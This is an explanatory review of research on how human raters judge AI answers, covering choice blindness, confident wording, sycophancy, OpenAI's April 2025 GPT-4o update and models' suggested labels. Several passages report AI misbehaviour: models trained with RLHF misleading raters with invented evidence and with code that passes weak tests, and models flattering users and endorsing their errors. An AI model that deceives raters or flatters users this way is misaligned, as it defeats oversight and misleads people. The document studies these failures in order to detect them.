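### What a written reason is worth

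A developer might ask raters to justify their choices and discard labels that come with poor explanations. How well this works depends on how often raters write a good explanation for a choice they did not make. Suppose raters give a good explanation for 80% of the choices they did make. A good explanation would then multiply the odds that the rater made the recorded choice by four if raters also gave one for 20% of the choices they did not make, but would leave the odds unchanged if they did so for 80%.

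Choice-blindness experiments are closer to the second case. When Wu's participants did not report a swap, the reasons they gave were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and writing time. Johansson and colleagues found the same for the length, detail and certainty of spoken reasons. A rater's fluent explanation for choosing an answer is therefore weak evidence that they preferred it.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent their reasons for real choices, but their method cannot settle whether they do. When people explain a real choice, the photograph in front of them is also the one they remember, so a reason that fits it could come from the photograph or from memory. A swap separates these two sources, and Wu's participants drew on their original answer more often than on the displayed one.

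Written reasons can still expose work with no specific content and reveal factual mistakes. For example, a reviewer could check the claim of the participant who called the "morning star" answer accurate, whichever answer that participant preferred. Developers could also hide both answers while raters write their reasons, so that raters could not take their reasons from the page, although this would partly test memory. Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. The experiment included neither approach.

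Language models that replace human raters can also defend choices they did not make. Wu asked 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could still see their earlier replies, so the test depended more on rereading than on memory. When Wu removed the reasoning from those replies, leaving only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave way far more often when told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate was 91.4% among the 13 models with a valid version of this test.

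### When the explanation changes the preference

Accepting a swap can also change what people choose later. In a 2013 study, Johansson and colleagues did the card trick with 40 people and then showed them the same pairs again. People repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time when there had been one. They repeated it 43.8% of the time after swaps they had missed and 82.5% of the time after swaps they had noticed. This last difference may partly reflect weak preferences, which would make people both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds.

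Looking at the rejected face for longer could have made people like it more, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They openly gave some people the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds, without suggesting that they had chosen it. These people later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had been tricked.

Taya and colleagues also objected that the order of ratings in the first experiment could have influenced people's later choices. After each explanation, people rated both faces, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. But a swap still reduced consistency from 83.3% to about 62% in the second experiment, which had no ratings.

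Taya and colleagues measured the effect of explaining a choice separately from the effect of a swap. A few minutes after choosing, people rated each face individually. They rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one when they had given no reason for the choice, 0.91 above when they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 above when they had explained a swapped one. About two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58, so the effect of explaining had disappeared.

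Political attitudes may shift for longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered survey answers in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had to give reasons than among those who only read the answer back. People's memory of their answers can change too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 68% of the altered answers that people had accepted were later recalled as closer to the alteration, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

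The effect does not always extend to decisions that matter more to people. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered answers to a Swedish election survey, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Some then changed their voting intentions. When Rieznik and colleagues tried a similar method in Argentina, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

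Nobody has tested whether defending an AI answer they did not choose changes raters' later labels. Raters usually see each pair only once, so the findings matter more to developers who repeat comparisons to check consistency. If explaining a choice strengthens it for a while, raters who have written a reason will look more consistent when they see the pair again soon. A developer could avoid this by asking for reasons on some pairs and repeating others.

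## Confident, persuasive and flattering answers

Asking raters for reasons reveals little about why they chose an answer. Researchers can learn more by changing an answer's style and checking whether raters judge it differently.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to summarise articles, write product descriptions from supplied details, and answer how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to set the style of each answer. For assertive answers, they told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well, and for cautious answers, to sound defensive and uncertain. They also used one instruction for simple words and another for technical ones. One group of raters scored each answer's overall quality, a second marked whether it contained any of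 seven kinds of error, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table shows how often the annotators and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Raters | Researchers | Raters' rate as a share of researchers' |
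|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers had about twice as many errors as cautious ones, but by the raters' count they had less than a third as many. Ranking the two styles by the raters' counts would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Technical language had little effect on the raters' counts.

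The doubling is less certain than the gap between raters and researchers. The percentages imply that the researchers found errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, and chance could account for part of that difference. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But chance is very unlikely to explain why raters reported errors in 2% of assertive answers when the researchers found them in 25%.

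The raters could have caught more errors. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and the median pay of over £13 an hour suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to check two answers for seven kinds of error, so few could have looked up much.

Assertive wording also seems to have kept raters from noticing errors they could have caught without looking anything up. Raters marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Without a style instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error. In an earlier experiment, they showed raters some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters rightly called these irrelevant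 but also marked them down for factual accuracy, even though the mismatch didn't make any true statement false.

More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

### Checking answers against the clock

Hosking and colleagues chose the style themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone would make a model more convincing. They used two small models that are now several generations old.

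The first task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. The second task was to write a program. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks had known correct answers, and raters earned more when they were right.

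The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. True accuracy barely changed with either reward model, and it also barely changed in programming.

| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
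|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin flip between the two options. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

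The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option at the start of an answer and the other at the end. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One rater approved a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which the model had made up. Wrong programs used to fail the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed all of the rater's three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on those tests.

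### How training finds the errors that raters miss

A model can become more misleading without any plan to mislead. Suppose half of its wrong answers contain an obvious error and half a subtle one, and raters approve 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones. They then approve 40% of all wrong answers, and seven in eight of those they approve are subtle. If training shifts the model's mistakes towards the approved mix, raters will approve

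0.875 × 70% + 0.125 × 10% = 62.5%

of its wrong answers, though they are exactly as careful as before. More training would push the figure towards 70%. This is the same kind of selection that increased the endorsement of users' mistakes in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

In programming, the researchers designed the reward to miss some errors. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave the full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, even if it failed every harder test.

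Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up produced much of the effect. In the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model being trained saw the passage, but it was cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

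They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. During training, the reward rose and so did accuracy, from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and did not rerun the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people who judge long documents often cannot check everything either, but the published paper did not mention it.

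The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but raters who had the passage still approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers. Whether training produces misleading answers probably depends on whether the model can earn the reward more easily by being right. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a model rewarded for true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often. The programming result has separate problems. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and they suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense code.

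*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In one of its tests, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading true statements.

### Three reasons for approving a wrong answer

Suppose a rater approves a confident but wrong answer about a drug's side effects. The rater may lack the medical knowledge to spot the mistake. They may not have checked, even though a minute's search would have revealed it. Or they may take the drug themselves and like being told that it is safe. All three cases produce the same label but need different remedies. A rater who cannot spot the mistake needs expertise or better tools, and one who does not check needs more time or a reason to make the effort. Neither remedy would help much with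 a rater who likes being agreed with.

Wen and colleagues' raters mostly seem to have been unable to tell whether answers were correct within the time limit, since they worked as hard as before and earned more for correct verdicts. Hosking and colleagues' raters probably did little checking. But being unable to spot errors is hard to separate from not checking for them, because a rater who sees nothing suspicious has little reason to check.

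*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge postconditions, lines of code that state what must be true after a function has run. Those who caught a wrong postcondition took significantly longer than those who accepted one, but the two groups were about equally confident. The paper concludes that finding errors takes effort. However, a programmer who cannot see an error would also finish quickly, because the code looks correct. When participants thought a postcondition was wrong, they often worked through an example that would break it, but usually to confirm an existing suspicion. Even an expert may therefore never properly check an error that raises no suspicion.

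Raters may also fail to notice whether an answer agrees with the user. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), language models often respond ambiguously to factual errors, and the phrases that correct or affirm the user make up only a small part of a response. The study's annotators needed lengthy training to find these phrases. A rater comparing two long answers could easily choose one that leaves the user's mistake uncorrected because they missed the correction in the other.

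### Do raters like being agreed with?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origins of this behavior in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed an answer's chance by more than about six percentage points.

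This does not show that raters enjoyed agreement. Users are often right, and raters should usually prefer an answer that accepts a correct claim to one that disputes it.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and showed raters an answer that endorsed the misconception and another that explained why it was wrong. They generated 4,096 versions of the false answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, to make it as persuasive as possible. Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The raters were not the users who supposedly held these beliefs, and they could not look anything up. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people can tell a true explanation from a persuasive false one, and provides little evidence that they like agreement.

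Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated justified from unjustified agreement by using a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The model's judgements matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claims than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

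| Comparisons | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries to capture a range of values. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

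The +23.4 figure stands out. People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so an answer that accepts a bad moral claim may be taking the voter's side in a real dispute. The Anthropic raters chose as if they had written the request, so they had less reason to care. We would expect this pattern if people like being agreed with. But the datasets also differ in their models and topics, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons, so some figures may be imprecise.

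Experiments in which people talk to a model about their own lives give more direct evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, believing it to be more capable and more moral.

More flattery does not always raise ratings, though. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings generally peaked for responses in the middle, which were supportive but balanced, and mostly fell for openly sycophantic ones. The drop appeared smaller in some relationship conflicts.

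Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were deliberately sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or asked it for feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

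These participants seem to have disliked being challenged more than they enjoyed extra flattery. The ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users on 71.7% of questions in one test of opinions. But the ratings do not show that people preferred wrong answers. Participants discussed questions with no correct answer, such as the four-day week, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

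Human preferences may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than Sharma and colleagues suggested. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models after each stage of training (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

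This is stronger evidence about when sycophancy appears than about human raters. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, one of the three models. Example answers may also reflect earlier human preferences if developers take them from a model trained on those preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

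OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

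A thumbs-up is an especially ambiguous label. The user sees only one answer, so their approval doesn't show whether they would have preferred a more critical one. They are also judging a reply to their own question, often about their own life or work. If the advice is bad, they may not find out until weeks after rating it.

The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between answers, and patterns of use. The trial had the same weakness as the training because both counted users' approval as success. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns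 block a release even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so the size of that data's effect is unknown.

### When confidence deserves trust

Raters who favour confident answers are not necessarily being careless. People who know a subject often do speak with more certainty about it, and a model might do the same. Suppose confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged answers 50% of the time. When a rater compares one of each and exactly one is right, the right one is the confident answer with probability

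(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

A rater who knows nothing about the subject would do well to choose the confident answer every time, because confidence is the best evidence they have. It would be unfair to criticize this as deference.

The argument fails when tone does not reflect accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction set the tone, so it carried no information about how accurate the model's answers were. The raters did not know this and may have judged accuracy by tone, a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

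Training on labels that reward confidence creates a further problem, because a model can raise its score by sounding confident about everything, including the questions it gets wrong. Once hedged answers disappear, tone no longer helps readers choose between answers. Rewarding confidence in preference labels can therefore be harmful even when confidence is a reasonable cue for readers to follow.

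Accurate confidence scores also don't necessarily help people make better decisions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw a system's confidence score beside its answer. The scores made their trust more appropriate, but their decisions were no more accurate, because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score.

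### Separating trust from deference

Researchers would have to control tone and accuracy separately to distinguish reasonable trust from deference. They could write each answer, right or wrong, in a confident and a hedged version with the same factual content. Confident answers would be right more often for one group of raters, while tone would be assigned at random for another. Both groups would first complete practice items and learn the correct answers. Raters whose trust is reasonable should follow tone in the first group and learn to ignore it in the second, while raters who defer would follow it in both.

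The researchers could also put a reliable source one click away. If raters open it less often for confident answers even when tone is assigned at random, the tone is discouraging them from checking. If raters approve a confident answer after opening the source and seeing that the answer is wrong, ignorance doesn't explain their approval.

Palod and colleagues carried out part of such a test. They showed 125 school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve themselves. Half of the answers were correct. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

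| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

An explanation that helped people judge answers would widen the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong ones, whereas one that only made them more trusting would raise both equally. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's judgement, and that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments were "persuasive but not informative".

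Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The full reasoning increased the difference between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided arguments did, and even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. The two-sided arguments stand out for reducing acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the six-point gap between the answer alone and the two-sided version could be due to chance.

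The design could also separate the three reasons for approving a wrong answer, but researchers would need to change the task in three ways, one at a time.

| Change to the task | Cannot tell | Does not check | Likes being agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a reliable source beside the answer | Fewer wrong approvals | Fewer wrong approvals | Little change |
| Let raters look things up, and pay them more for correct verdicts | Depends on whether they can follow what they find | Fewer wrong approvals | May admit the answer is wrong but still prefer it |
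| Use answers that endorse a belief the rater does not hold | Little change | Little change | Fewer wrong approvals |

There is some evidence for the first prediction. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. For the last row, researchers would have to ask raters about their own beliefs before the task, which Sharma and colleagues did not do. They would also have to ask separately whether each answer is correct and whether the rater prefers it, because someone who likes being agreed with may answer the two questions differently.

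## Raters shown a model's suggested label

In many labelling projects, a model suggests a label for each item, and a rater confirms or changes it. Developers call this pre-annotation and use it because checking a label should take less time than choosing one. In preference labelling, the model would mark one of two outputs as better, and the rater would approve or reverse its choice.

Showing raters a model's suggested label is the closest that labelling comes to an agree/disagree question, because the suggestion gives them something to agree with. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used almost the same form as a survey question when they showed people a figure for a company's emissions "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?" Saying no can also take more work, because the rater may then have to find the right answer.

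Survey organisations have a similar problem when one worker checks another's coding. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers who could see the first coder's answer missed at least half of the errors. Checkers who can't see that answer find more errors, but they cost more and make mistakes of their own.

### The same quotes with and without suggestions

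Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how suggestions affect labels on a subjective task. They took 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Crowdworkers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" for someone whose workplace had influenced a decision. Five raters labelled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody took part in more than one version.

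The control group saw only the quote. Another group also saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, and another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For the last group, the software had already highlighted the suggested labels on the form. In total, 410 people took part, including those in repeats with a Llama model and with conversations from Boston.

For each quote, the researchers calculated

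overlap = GPT-4's labels that enough raters also applied / all of GPT-4's labels.

| Raters out of five who had to apply the label | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

An unaided majority left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. Majorities that saw the suggestions reached an overlap of 81% with GPT-4, so they must have adopted at least two-thirds of the labels the unaided majority left out. The label for people who based their decision on data was applied to 4 quotes in the control group and 19 in the group that saw the plain list.

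Majority voting can make a moderate influence look large. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of applying a doubtful label, so a majority of five raters will apply it 32% of the time. If the model suggests that label and 30% of raters accept any suggestion, each rater's chance rises to 58%, and a majority applies the label 65% of the time.

Raters took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. By contrast, *AnnoABSA* (2026) found that suggestions cut the time per item from 35 to 24 seconds in a small test on a different task.

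Raters who saw suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on test quotes that nearly all earlier raters had labelled the same way. Those quotes were easy, so the test could not show whether suggestions improved or worsened judgement on difficult ones.

### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Comparison with the control group shows that the suggestions changed the labels, but not that raters stopped using their own judgment. A suggestion may have reminded a rater of a label they had overlooked among the 20. The quotes had no agreed correct labels, so Schroeder and colleagues could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

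Most projects have no control group and know only how often raters accept suggestions. Suppose a share g of raters accept everything, and the rest accept a suggestion only when it is right. If the model is right on a share a of items, then

acceptance rate = g + (1 − g) × a.

An acceptance rate of 85% could result if the model is right 85% of the time and all raters judge carefully. It could also result if the model is right 70% of the time, half the raters accept every label, and the rest judge carefully, or if the model is right half the time and 70% of the raters accept every label.

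A rising acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Between two versions of the interface, acceptance of right advice rose from 68% to 77%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56% to 65%. Total acceptance therefore rose from about 65% to 74%, but people were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong.

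Suggestions can also hide that a rater has no opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When participants weren't rewarded for accuracy, those with access to the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Raters with no opinion may therefore stop pressing an "unsure" button once a suggestion appears beside it.

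### Deliberately wrong suggestions

A rater who accepts a suggestion that the researchers know is wrong either did not check it or could not see the error. Beck and colleagues wrote their suggestions by hand to control the errors. Their 2,784 participants checked figures against ten tables from company reports. The researchers measured performance on seven of the tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one.

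Participants caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules about which figures counted. Someone who accepts every suggestion misses all three kinds of error, so such people can account for at most 18% of the responses. Most of the missed rule errors must therefore have another cause. Participants may have found the suggested figure in the table without realising that the rules excluded it.

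Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than the other half, as expected if they were satisficing. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Their advantage in accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a sceptical rater catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct suggestions, while a trusting rater catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 77% of the time and the trusting rater 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the trusting rater 89%.

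Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included such a group. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. The supposed AI consistently made one kind of mistake. On the samples it got wrong, unaided participants made errors 4% of the time and assisted participants 32% to 35% of the time. Nearly everyone could do the task alone, so lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

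The effect also persisted after the researchers removed the suggestions. Participants who had previously seen them made errors on 15% to 24% of that kind of sample, compared with 6% for those who had always worked alone. A developer who wants unaided labels for comparison should therefore collect them from people who have not yet used the suggestions.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced raters, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with a suggested category. When the suggestion was right, all experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions includes any help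 from the right ones, so it overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

### Testing suggestions when no answer is known

Researchers cannot plant a wrong suggestion when two outputs differ only in matters of taste, but they can randomise the suggestion, telling half the raters that a model preferred output A and the other half that it preferred B. This works like giving half of a survey sample a statement and the other half its opposite.

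Suppose 75% of raters accept the model's suggestion when it is A, and 55% accept it when it is B. By the same calculation as for surveys, 30% of raters follow any suggestion, and 64% of the others prefer A. This estimate would be wrong if raters followed one suggestion more readily than the other, perhaps because A is longer or more confidently worded.

Another method is to collect the rater's own answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what a text reveals about its writer, showed raters the model's label only after they had committed to their own. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

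Having raters label each item before they see the model's suggestion preserves an independent label and shows who then changes their mind. It also loses much of the time the suggestions were meant to save. Raters who have already committed to an answer may defend it, so the changes probably understate how much a suggestion would influence someone who saw it from the start.

Suggestions do not always have a visible effect. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists edited a model's drafts of structured cancer records and reached a kappa of 0.844. They then redid 196 cases without the drafts, and their agreement barely changed. If both had just been accepting the drafts, their agreement should have dropped sharply. However, an effect that shifted both pathologists' answers in the same way might not change kappa.

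### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Developers often use human labels to test models. If raters saw a model's suggestions while labeling, the test partly compares the model with itself. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect using the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few incorrect ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both calculations. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

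The inflation also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose model A is right on 70% of yes/no items. Raters see its suggestions, accept all the right ones and correct 40% of the wrong ones. Their labels then match A's on

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%

of items, although only 82% of the labels are correct. Now take model B, which is also right 70% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes and suggested nothing. It matches the labels on 0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 63% of items. Even if B were right 80% of the time, it would score only 69% and appear much worse than A.

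*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) shows the extreme case, in which no human checks the model's labels. The researchers compared 60 search systems using relevance labels from people and from Umbrela, a language-model tool. The two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela to reorder every system's results. Judged by the human labels, this improved the results, but disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones.

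The same problem would arise if a judge model suggested preference labels and its developers then reported how often it agreed with "human" preferences. The simplest protection is a separate test set labeled by raters who see no suggestions.

### Where suggestions improve labels

Unaided raters can be less accurate than the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Judged against high-quality reference labels, individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. Using the unaided labels as the standard would have marked many of the AI's correct verdicts as wrong.

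Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for raters on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and where people did better than the AI. The most useful kind showed raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages but not its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

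In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked at harder questions, again choosing those on which a model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

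The benefit can also disappear as raters improve. In a later round of the fact-checking experiments, raters from the same pool had more practice, and unaided they were right 82.7% of the time across the full set of sentences. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

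## What reading traces and response times reveal

A preference label shows which answer a rater chose. Software can also record how much of each answer they read and how long they took to decide. Researchers have used such records to look for careless raters and to estimate how strongly people preferred the answer they chose. These two uses conflict because a rater may answer quickly out of carelessness or because one answer is obviously better.

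### Reading with the mouse

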